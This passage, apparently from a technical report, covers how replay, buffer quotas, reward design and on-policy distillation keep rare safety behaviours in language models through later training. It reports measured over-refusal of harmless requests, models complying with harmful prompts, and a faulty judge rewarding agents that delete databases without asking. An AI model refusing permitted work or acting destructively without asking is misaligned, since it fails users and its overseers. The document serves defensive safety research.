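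The pattern held when the researchers repeated one task order with other random seeds. A single run on Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result, with ER raising over-refusal on OR-Bench from 79.0% to 91.6% and DER raising it to 82.4%. The extra training steps that replay requires don't explain the differences, because a control run with the same batches and number of steps but no replay loss differed from ordinary fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points.

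Over-refusal did not show up in the task scores. Mistral's final score for code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 out of 100 with and without replay, while its over-refusal rate ranged from 4% to 66%.

The weighting may have strengthened ER's effects. The training code averaged the loss on replay examples separately from the loss on task examples, so a replay example alone in its batch counted as much as all the task examples together. If the researchers had mixed the 500 examples into the data, each would have counted about as much as any other example. They didn't vary β or the buffer size, and a smaller weight might achieve a better balance. Buzzega and colleagues found that setting both weights to 0.5 gave stable results for images.

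### Matching an earlier model also preserves its faults

DER left each model behaving much as it had before fine-tuning, including its flaws. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three-quarters of the harmless ones on OR-Bench. Fine-tuning alone had reduced Llama's over-refusal, but DER prevented that reduction.

The stored examples did not contain these faults, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept a harmful prompt only if the original model had refused it, and a harmless one only if the model had answered it. DER therefore never trained Mistral to comply with a harmful request. It kept the model's outputs nearly constant on 500 prompts, and the outputs on similar prompts apparently changed little too, even for prompts Mistral had always complied with. ER used the same prompts but trained on refusals from the dataset, which were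 probably worded differently from Mistral's own. Mistral then began to refuse many other requests that it had previously answered.

DER works much better with a safer teacher. Alssum and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless, then used it as the teacher. After fine-tuning on grade-school math, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time without replay and 0.5% with DER. After fine-tuning on code, they succeeded 46.4% of the time without replay and 0.5% with DER. DER lowered accuracy on the math problems by about 3 points, from 24.8% to 22.0%.

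Those models also refused more harmless requests. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, DER held attack success on the math model to 2.3%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the over-refusal rate was 14.4% instead of 1.3%. The comparison doesn't include the teacher's own over-refusal rate, so it's unclear whether DER increased over-refusal or only preserved what the teacher already had.

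DER is therefore a good choice when the earlier model already handles the trigger situation correctly. A developer should test the teacher on each listed behavior before saving its scores, since an agent that asks before only half of its irreversible deletions would be a poor teacher. If the teacher fails on a behavior, the buffer needs correct responses and a loss that trains on them. DER++ allows both, but on Mistral its over-refusal was much closer to ER's than to DER's. On-policy replay goes beyond stored responses by using an earlier model as the teacher on responses that the current model has just written.

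### Harmless examples reduce over-refusal

Over-refusal also depends on what the buffer contains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the DER++ training of Mistral with 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples instead of 350 and 150. They did this for two task orders:

| Task order | Buffer (harmful:harmless) | Attack success | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 58.8% |
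| Science, summaries, code | 50:50 | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 70:30 | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 50:50 | 7.9% | 50.0% |

The extra harmless examples lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. This tradeoff looks good in the second task order and more debatable in the first. Even with the balanced buffer, Mistral refused more than three times as many harmless requests as it had originally. Two task orders on one model are too few to settle on a ratio.

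The harmless examples should closely resemble the trigger situation. Helpful answers to odd-sounding chat questions may stop a model from refusing too much in chat, but they don't show an agent which deletions are routine. A buffer of only cases where the agent should ask before deleting could teach it to ask every time. For harmful system prompts, the matching examples would be strict or unusual system prompts that the model should still obey.

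### How much safety data to add

A few hundred examples are often enough to teach a model ordinary refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. A few hundred, or about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss of general ability. With too many, the models started to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, because they resembled dangerous ones. The models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how many examples it takes to preserve refusals a model has already learned.

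Alssum and colleagues tested preservation more directly. When they used DER while fine-tuning on partly harmful math data, attack success was 2.3% with 250 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. Even 50 examples, about 1% of the task data, provided most of the protection. But the examples were all variations on one common behavior, so this doesn't show that 50 examples could protect 50 different behaviors.

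Plain mixing worked less well over several rounds of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on medicine, then law, then code. Their safety score averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. On Llama 2, it fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without protection, and to 64.8 when safety examples made up 10% of each dataset. Replay prevented about 44% of the loss on both models. Part of the remaining loss could be in truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals may do little to protect.

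The source of the examples may also have limited the benefit. They came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. In separate experiments, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) found in *GR-SAP* that mixing in BeaverTails examples labeled safe could make a model much less safe than adding nothing. Llama 3's rate of harmful responses rose from 6.3% to 31.6%. They attribute the increase to noisy, low-quality examples. A developer should read a sample of any public dataset before replaying it, because a safety label doesn't guarantee that a response is worth learning.

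### Choosing which examples to replay

A developer who can replay only a limited number of safety examples can try to pick the most useful ones. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing them. They drew safety examples from a pool of 2,483 released by Bianchi and colleagues and mixed them with 20,000 general instructions.

A classifier sorted the pool into four kinds of behavior: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. Pham and colleagues then added 50 examples of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. A random sample would also replay the pool's needless refusals, such as declining to research Kentucky's robbery laws, and sorting makes it possible to leave them out.

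Their behavior-aware sampling keeps only the refusals of harmful requests and covers a range of harm categories. The version in the table takes equal numbers from each category. A reward model scored responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful):

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals, equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
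| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The paper's abstract reports up to 41% less harmful output from 0.05% extra data. For a dataset of 20,000, that would be 10 examples, but the smallest set in the tables has 50. The tables show a 41% drop, from 2.37 to 1.39, with 100 examples, or 0.5% of the data. That result came from another version of the method, which picks the refusals closest in meaning to reference examples from each category.

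Careful selection helps, but the number of examples matters more. Training with 150 selected examples scored about as well as training with 200 random ones would. With 1,000 examples, the two methods were almost equal.

Most of these runs used Llama 2 7B, apparently without its chat training, so they mainly measure how well the examples teach refusals. Selection also helped on models that already had safety training. Using 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.70 with selected refusals and 0.83 with random examples, and Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 0.97 and 1.09, respectively.

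Selecting only refusals leaves out the harmless examples that reduced over-refusal on Mistral. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added more safety data. The rule also doesn't work as is for behaviors that aren't refusals. An agent that asks which of two databases to delete is still helping with a legitimate request, so a filter that looks for refusals of harmful requests would discard that example.

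### Generating examples when the originals are unavailable

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has the original safety data. *GR-SAP* gets a substitute from the model itself. Fang and colleagues tell the model that it once refused a request in a named domain, such as theft or privacy violation, and ask it to repeat the request. They also supply the first words of the reply, so the model continues by writing a request.

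The researchers generate 512 requests in each of 38 domains, then remove near-duplicates, requests unrelated to the domain, and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable. The model answers the remaining requests normally. When a classifier called WildGuard flags an answer as unsafe, the researchers tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then store the refusal. The process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

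They then fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including math, sentence completion and medical questions, with generated safety examples as 10% of the data. These are the average shares of harmful responses:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | BeaverTails examples | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
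| Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 16.4% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 37.3% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

For OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, the generated examples worked about as well as the originals, which gave a rate of 0.6%. Aegis, another public dataset, did slightly better than the generated examples on Mistral (12.8%) but made OLMo 2 worse (2.5%).

Revising the unsafe answers was essential on Llama 3. Unfiltered and unrevised, the generated examples lowered the harmful rate only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. This is consistent with the results for DER. A model trained on its own unrevised answers mostly learns to keep doing what it already does, including its mistakes.

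Adding more generated data sometimes made the model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised its share from 10% to nearly 30% in the math runs, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses to one set of test prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that a large amount of generated data adds noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries, but they didn't test this.

The evaluation also doesn't measure over-refusal. Because the revision step turns every flagged answer into a refusal, the models may have become more likely to refuse in general, as Mistral did under ER. WildGuard both picked the answers to revise and judged the finished models, which could favor the method. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral's average on a pronoun test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%, with large differences between runs.

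To preserve a rare behavior, such as an agent pausing before a deletion, a developer would have to change the procedure. Its 38 domains are all subjects that a user might ask about, and its prompt assumes that the model refused, so it would not produce a transcript of an agent pausing. The developer could ask the model to write situations that call for the behavior, correct its responses by hand or with a stronger model, and save the results before later training begins. If the developer waited until the behavior had weakened, more responses would need correcting.

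### Why each behavior needs a minimum quota

A replay buffer can be large enough overall and still contain almost no examples of a particular behavior. Suppose a developer adds 500 replay examples to 5,000 task examples and trains in batches of 16. One pass through the data takes about 344 batches. If the buffer covers 50 behaviors equally, each gets 10 examples and appears about once every 34 batches. A behavior that makes up only 0.2% of the buffer gets one example, which appears once in the whole pass.

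That gives the behavior a long time to weaken. If training on the new task lowers the model's refusal margin by 0.002 per step, the margin falls by about 0.07 between appearances when there are 10 examples, and by 0.69 when there is one. A single example also shows the model only one version of the situation. Copying it ten times would make it appear more often without adding variety, so a quota should count distinct examples.

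Choosing examples at random makes matters worse, because a rare behavior may not get into the buffer at all. If a behavior makes up a share s of a large pool, the chance that B random draws all miss it is

(1 − s)^B

For s = 0.002 and B = 500, the chance that the buffer misses a given behavior is about 37%. With 20 such behaviors, it would miss about seven on average. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) gives the same formula for equally common classes. To reduce these misses in buffers that fill up as data arrives, it proposes discarding examples from whichever class has the most once the buffer is full.

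Experiments with images support the concern. In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019), one task had 2,000 examples and the others had 200 each. With a randomly filled buffer, accuracy on the small tasks was very low. In *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (Kim, Jeong and Kim, 2020), a model trained on photographs containing 70 kinds of object, some much rarer than others, forgot the rarer kinds more. This also happened with a method that uses no buffer, so the contents of the buffer can't be the only cause.

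Kim and colleagues set each class's share of the buffer with the formula

pᵢ = nᵢ^ρ / Σ nⱼ^ρ

where nᵢ is the number of examples of class i seen so far, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. A value of 1 reproduces the original proportions, and 0 gives every class an equal share. Take a pool with 4,990 ordinary refusals and 10 examples of asking before a deletion. In a buffer of 500, the rare behavior gets 1 place with ρ = 1, about 21 with ρ = 0.5, and 250 with ρ = 0. The pool has only 10 examples of it, so the developer would have to write more to fill even the 21 places.

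A fixed minimum is simpler and easier to check. Ten distinct examples per behavior is a reasonable starting point, since two of Li and colleagues' models learned refusals tied to a marker from 10 to 20 examples, but nobody has established the right number. Keeping a behavior may take fewer examples than teaching it, but more may be needed because a dangerous situation is harder to recognize than a fixed marker.

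Quotas for each rare behavior fill the buffer quickly. With 20 rare behaviors, ten trigger examples and ten matching harmless ones for each take up 400 of the 500 places, leaving 100 for ordinary refusals. A developer can enlarge the buffer, which lengthens training and may increase over-refusal, or find out whether replaying examples of one behavior also helps preserve another. If replaying refusals of harmful user requests also keeps a model from following harmful system prompts, the second behavior may need few examples of its own. The developer can check this by leaving the system-prompt examples out of the buffer in a trial run, then testing whether the model still refuses to follow harmful system prompts.

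Nobody appears to have tested quotas for rare safety behaviors. Pham and colleagues balanced harm categories, but all of these concern refusals in chat, and their main scores are averages that could hide a loss in any one category. Fang and colleagues also came close. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of their generated data, and they raised the share of requests that led to such answers to half of the replay examples whenever they had enough. Since they also corrected the answers, their results don't show how much the larger share contributed. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes sampling by category to keep sparse risks in a training set of 811,897 examples, but that set was for training a classifier that screens text, not for replay.

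The same problem affects replay that starts only when a test detects damage. After each round of training, Guo, Wu and Yiu checked their models on 200 harmful prompts, and ran 200 steps of replay if the refusal rate had fallen by more than 5% of its original value. This happened in only 3 of 15 rounds, partly because the full *SafeAnchor* method also restricts how training can change the weights. The full method kept Llama 2's safety score at 85.2, compared with 64.8 for plain mixing. But losing a behavior that only one of the 200 prompts tests would barely change the overall refusal rate. To detect such a loss, each behavior would need its own threshold and enough prompts to test it.

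## Reinforcement learning that never reaches the rare situation

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it generates itself, so its choices affect which situations it trains on. For example, an agent that has learned to stay away from production databases stops generating transcripts in which it must decide whether to delete one. Its training then no longer covers that decision, and its habit of asking before deleting can weaken like any other unused behavior.

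A model can also encounter the trigger situation regularly and respond safely every time. The training data then contains no failures to penalize.

Researchers have studied how game-playing agents and simulated robots forget dangers they have learned to avoid. The evidence from language models concerns general skills and ordinary refusals, not rare safety behaviors.

### Agents that forget the dangers they avoid

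*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and stores the result in a replay buffer for training.

In their simplest game, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but going over the edge ends the game. A good player climbs and then steps back near the top. The network learned this quickly, but as training continued, falls became a tiny share of its data. It drifted toward climbing all the time, so it kept falling off.

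A larger penalty for falling has no effect once the falls have left the replay buffer. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem. If an agent falls 100 times early on and then stops falling, falls make up 1% of its data after 10,000 steps and 0.001% after 10 million.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each failure, the states just before it go into a permanent danger buffer. Safe states go into another buffer, and every training batch for the fear model draws half its states from each, however rare failures have become. The main network then learns to predict

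y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

where r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, max Q is the best estimate of later reward from there, F is the fear model's output and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game λ was 40, so a state with an estimated 50% chance of catastrophe cost 20, while a step could earn at most 1. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

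Sampling stored catastrophes more often to train the main network did not help. Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent also needs to recognize the danger zone leading up to a catastrophe. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model detected danger only five moves ahead, too late to prevent many failures. Similarly, the useful examples for a coding agent are the steps before a deletion, when the agent can still ask whether to proceed.

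The method did not always reduce failures. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher but died about as often as those without one.

*Hazard Compression*, a 2026 conference paper, found a similar loop in agents that train partly on synthetic experience, which a diffusion model generates after learning from the agent's stored experience. When a penalty taught the agent to respect a safety constraint, hazardous events disappeared from the stored experience. The diffusion model was regularly retrained on that experience, so it became much worse at reproducing those events. Its score on a measure of this ability fell from 13.3% to 0.6%.

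Reserving memory for rare hazardous events and including them whenever the generator was retrained brought the measure back to 8.6%. That is only about two-thirds of the original level, but constraint violations fell by 99.8% on a simulated movement task with a speed limit.

On a second task, the generator still reproduced hazards well, but the weight of the safety penalty grew out of control. Introducing the penalty gradually and limiting the size of gradients mostly fixed this. A developer should therefore check whether dangerous cases are missing before adding a memory for them.

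If a developer trains a language model on a fixed list of prompts, changes in the model's behavior don't remove prompts from training. The situation that triggers a safety behavior can still drop out of training if an agent must take many steps to reach it, or if the developer builds new environments from logs of the latest model's behavior.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning damages old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The versions trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty kept their old skills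 almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer in one wording 30% of the time, and the right answer in another wording 10% of the time. If the reward treats both wordings equally, ideal training removes the wrong answers and keeps the wordings in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the less common wording would also make the model always right, but it would push that wording to 100%, for a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

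Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution under certain conditions, which large neural networks don't generally meet. Their experiments measure the divergence in the opposite direction:

average over new-task prompts x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in small image classifiers and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58% in the classifiers. When supervised fine-tuning used the correct labels closest to a classifier's original outputs, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The training data therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

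*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on larger models. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved slightly.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
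| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Generating the responses only once, before training, was not enough.

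### Closeness on the new task says little about other situations

Neither study establishes what happens to safety behaviors. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but averaged their scores with those from three other tasks. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with GRPO to follow instructions, that average fell by 3.4 points. If the whole loss came from the two safety datasets, their scores fell by an average of 8.5 points. Anthropic's persistence experiment doesn't show what happens either, because its reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness.

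*RL's Razor* measures KL divergence only on prompts from the new task. Two models can respond identically to every math problem but differently to a harmful system prompt. For example, Li and colleagues planted refusals tied to a marker, and their models behaved almost normally until the marker appeared. Measuring KL divergence on ordinary prompts would have shown hardly any change.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which suggests that training doesn't disturb new and old tasks together consistently enough for a large divergence to be a reliable warning. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a divergence of 3.0 after supervised fine-tuning on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, its divergence was 34.9, yet it lost only 0.9 points. Differences in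 response length may explain some of that gap, but a threshold chosen on one task still can't safely be applied to another.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, it began to damage old behavior when the new target was far from anything the model already did.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) directly measures safety in Qwen 2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on math or code, where a program can check the answers. It reports that safety held steady or improved across five sets of harmful prompts. However, these were ordinary harmful requests, and some of the models started from base versions with less safety training to lose.

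They also derive a limit on how much the safety of responses to a given prompt can change:

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here s is the chance that a kind of response is safe, g is the chance that it earns the reward, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Cov(s, w) measures whether safer responses tend to earn more or less reward, and E[w] is the average of w over the original model's responses. If reward and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

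The proof of this result assumes that training reaches the best possible response distribution separately for each prompt, as it could in a lookup table. It doesn't account for the side effects of shared weights, so the result doesn't guarantee that math training is harmless, even though a math reward has no bearing on a harmful system prompt.

### Refusals lost in reasoning training

Reasoning models often refuse fewer harmful requests than ordinary chat models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made from it by supervised fine-tuning. The original model responded safely to 82.8% of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the reasoning model to 38.3%.

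*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a similar gap between the same Qwen chat model and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On questions about deception, the chat model scored 0.91 for safety and the distilled model scored 0.35. The distilled model was not trained from that chat model, so the comparison does not show that safety was lost during training.

These cases are poor evidence against reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. They fit the finding that supervised fine-tuning on outside data does more damage.

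Some safety behavior that seems lost may still be in the weights. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, and found that its safety score on deception was 0.90 with reasoning off and 0.71 with it on. The weights are the same in both modes, so a tester should try both before concluding that training has erased a refusal.

### What restored the refusals

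Very little data can restore ordinary refusals. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten safety examples from each of three datasets, and its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. However, the share of harmless questions that sound alarming that it answered fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%.

The share of harmless questions the model answered depended partly on the training examples. After training on ten harmful requests from the R1-ACT dataset, it answered 43.8%. After training on the full set of 959 examples, which included harmless requests, it answered 81.2%. But training on the full set lowered its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 21.1%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, accuracy was 42.3% and the safety score was the same.

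In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also had models generate their own safety data. They added a note to each harmful prompt telling the model that the request was harmful and it should refuse. A classifier discarded any response it judged unsafe, and the model then trained on the rest with the note removed from the prompts. For harmless prompts, it trained on its normal responses. In Qwen3 4B, this reduced harmful responses on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6% but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.8% to 2.8%. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

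Without the note, the method brought no improvement on Qwen3 8B. In that version, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model responds to safely 20% of the time passes that test about once in 3,000 attempts, so the data mostly contained situations the model already handled well.

They also compared their method with online training on the smallest Qwen3 model. The first score below averages three rates of harmful responses and one rate of over-refusal, so lower is better:

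| Training of Qwen3 0.6B | Safety failures | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | 0 |
| THINKSAFE | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| THINKSAFE with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

Jia and colleagues got a better result from reinforcement learning. They trained the distilled DeepSeek model on prompts from a safety dataset, using a reward model to score its responses. The distilled model's score on a set of adversarial questions rose from 0.37 to 0.78, compared with 0.76 after supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. On a broader test of refusals, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.66, compared with 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on a difficult math competition also rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. Neither safety test measured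 over-refusal, so part of the gain could be a general reluctance to answer.

The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. Supervised fine-tuning worked well for Lee and colleagues, who used the model's own responses, and somewhat less well for Jia and colleagues, who used responses from DeepSeek-R1. In both studies, the repair stage included harmful requests and rewarded or demonstrated a safe response. Lee and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts, and their method assumes that the model can already refuse. An agent that has never learned to stop halfway through a task may produce few responses worth training on.

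### Put the trigger situation in the training environments

The simplest protection is to keep situations that trigger the safety behavior in reinforcement learning, even when the stage has another purpose. The developer can add a fixed number of harmful system prompts to the prompt set. An agent may need to start partway through a task, because it might otherwise fail early or take a route that avoids the risky decision. For example, the developer can save a transcript that ends a few steps before a risky deletion and let the model continue from there. Some episodes should start earlier, so that the agent also learns to recognize the danger while it can still choose another route.

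The environment must then reward the safe response. If it gives full marks for completing a cleanup and nothing for asking, adding it will train the agent not to ask. In the theory that Cho and colleagues use, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(g/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent asks 90% of the time and deletes without asking 10% of the time, and only deleting earns the reward. The optimal policy asks 77% of the time with β = 1, but only 0.04% of the time with β = 0.1.

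A better environment includes a simulated user who answers the question and a reward for deleting only what the user approved. As with replay, it should also include routine deletions, where asking earns no reward. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a comparable rule for chat, in which a response earns 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise.

### When all eight samples agree

Including the situation and rewarding it correctly still doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything from it. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

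advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a safe response gets a reward of 1, an unsafe one gets 0, and the model generates eight responses. If seven are safe and one is not, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each safe response then has an advantage of about 0.38 and the unsafe one has about −2.65, so the update pushes the model toward safe responses.

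If all eight responses are safe, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero). The advantages are also zero if all eight are unsafe, a problem that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for tasks where every attempt fails. In both cases, the rewards for that prompt don't change the model, though a KL penalty can still pull it toward its earlier version.

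If the model responds safely with probability p, all eight agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| Chance of a safe response | All eight agree | Mixed groups per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 77 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 570 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 992 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 570 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 77 |

The reward therefore does little to reinforce a well-learned behavior until that behavior has started to weaken. Suppose a trigger prompt comes up once every 100 training steps. If the model has a 99% chance of responding safely, a mixed group appears about once every 1,300 steps, compared with about once every 180 at 90%. If other training lowers the refusal margin by 0.0004 per step, as in the earlier invented example, the margin falls by about 0.5 between mixed groups at the 99% level. The reward may eventually stop the decline, but probably at a lower margin than the model started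 with.

Other parts of the reward can also drive what the model learns once safety scores stop varying. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes using GRPO, with groups of eight responses, to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recover from bad reasoning. The training rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe final answer. Answer safety leveled off early, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful than the exercise required, and over-refusal got worse as a side effect.

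The average reward doesn't show any of this, so the developer should log four counts for each trigger situation: how often training sampled it, and how many groups of responses were all safe, all unsafe or mixed. For agents, the log should count only episodes that reached the decision. If an agent told to clean up a server crashes before it finds the database, it gets no practice in asking for permission.

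If training rarely samples the situation, the developer can reserve more episodes for it or start episodes closer to the decision. If all responses in every group are unsafe, more sampling is unlikely to help, and the model first needs demonstrations, perhaps generated with a temporary instruction as in THINKSAFE. If all responses are safe, harder versions of the situation may produce some failures to learn from. Supervised replay and on-policy distillation can also keep training the behavior, because neither depends on differences in reward within a group.

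The developer should also read some of the responses in groups where every response received the same reward. A faulty judge might give full marks to eight agents that deleted the database without asking, and the log would show all eight as safe. Any filter that drops prompts with uniform rewards to save computation should make an exception for trigger situations. Otherwise it will drop those prompts as soon as the model handles them reliably, and nobody will see when the behavior starts to fail.

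## Holding the new model close to an earlier one

If developers saved a checkpoint while the model still handled a rare situation well, they can train the new model to match the checkpoint's outputs, limit how far its weights move from the checkpoint's, or combine the two sets of weights after training. Matching outputs requires prompts that lead to the rare situation. Methods that use only the weights need no such prompts, but they do not treat a rare safety behavior differently from anything else the model has learned.

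All the safety results below concern ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks in chat.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes its own responses to old prompts, and an earlier checkpoint (the teacher) supplies its probability for each token. Training reduces the KL divergence KL(π‖π_T), averaged over the positions in the student's responses, where π and π_T are the student's and teacher's distributions over possible next tokens at each position. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL because it weights each token by the student's probability. The developer stores only prompts. DER also matches an earlier model, but on stored responses, which may not contain the steps that a drifted agent takes. On-policy distillation can correct the agent at those steps.

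Suppose an agent's next token commits it to either asking about a deletion or going ahead. The teacher asks with probability 0.98 and the student with probability 0.5. The token for going ahead then scores ln(0.02/0.5), or −3.2, and the token for asking scores ln(0.98/0.5), or +0.67. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Unlike the rewards in GRPO, these scores don't vanish when eight sampled responses are all safe. They reach zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

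The strength of the correction depends on how much of the behavior is left. With two options, the reverse KL pushes the student's refusal margin m toward the teacher's margin m_T with a force of p(1 − p)(m_T − m), where p is the student's chance of refusing. Supervised training on a stored refusal pushes with a force of 1 − p. For a teacher with a margin of 4:

| Student's margin | Chance of refusing | Push from reverse KL | Push from a stored refusal |
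|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 2% | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| −7 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |

On-policy distillation trains the student only up to the teacher's level of caution, which should limit over-refusal if the teacher is well calibrated. It works best on a behavior that has weakened but still appears sometimes. Once the student almost never asks, it almost never samples the responses in which asking would score well, so a few supervised demonstrations would help more. The figures are only a guide because real refusals take many tokens and optimizers rescale the steps.

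Implementations differ in how many tokens they compare. The version that needs the least compute scores only the token the student sampled. If the student acts unsafely once in 1,000 responses and the teacher once in 10,000, the student will rarely sample the unsafe token, where the difference between the two models is large. Comparing the whole vocabulary includes that difference in every update.

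### Distilling during every stage or once at the end

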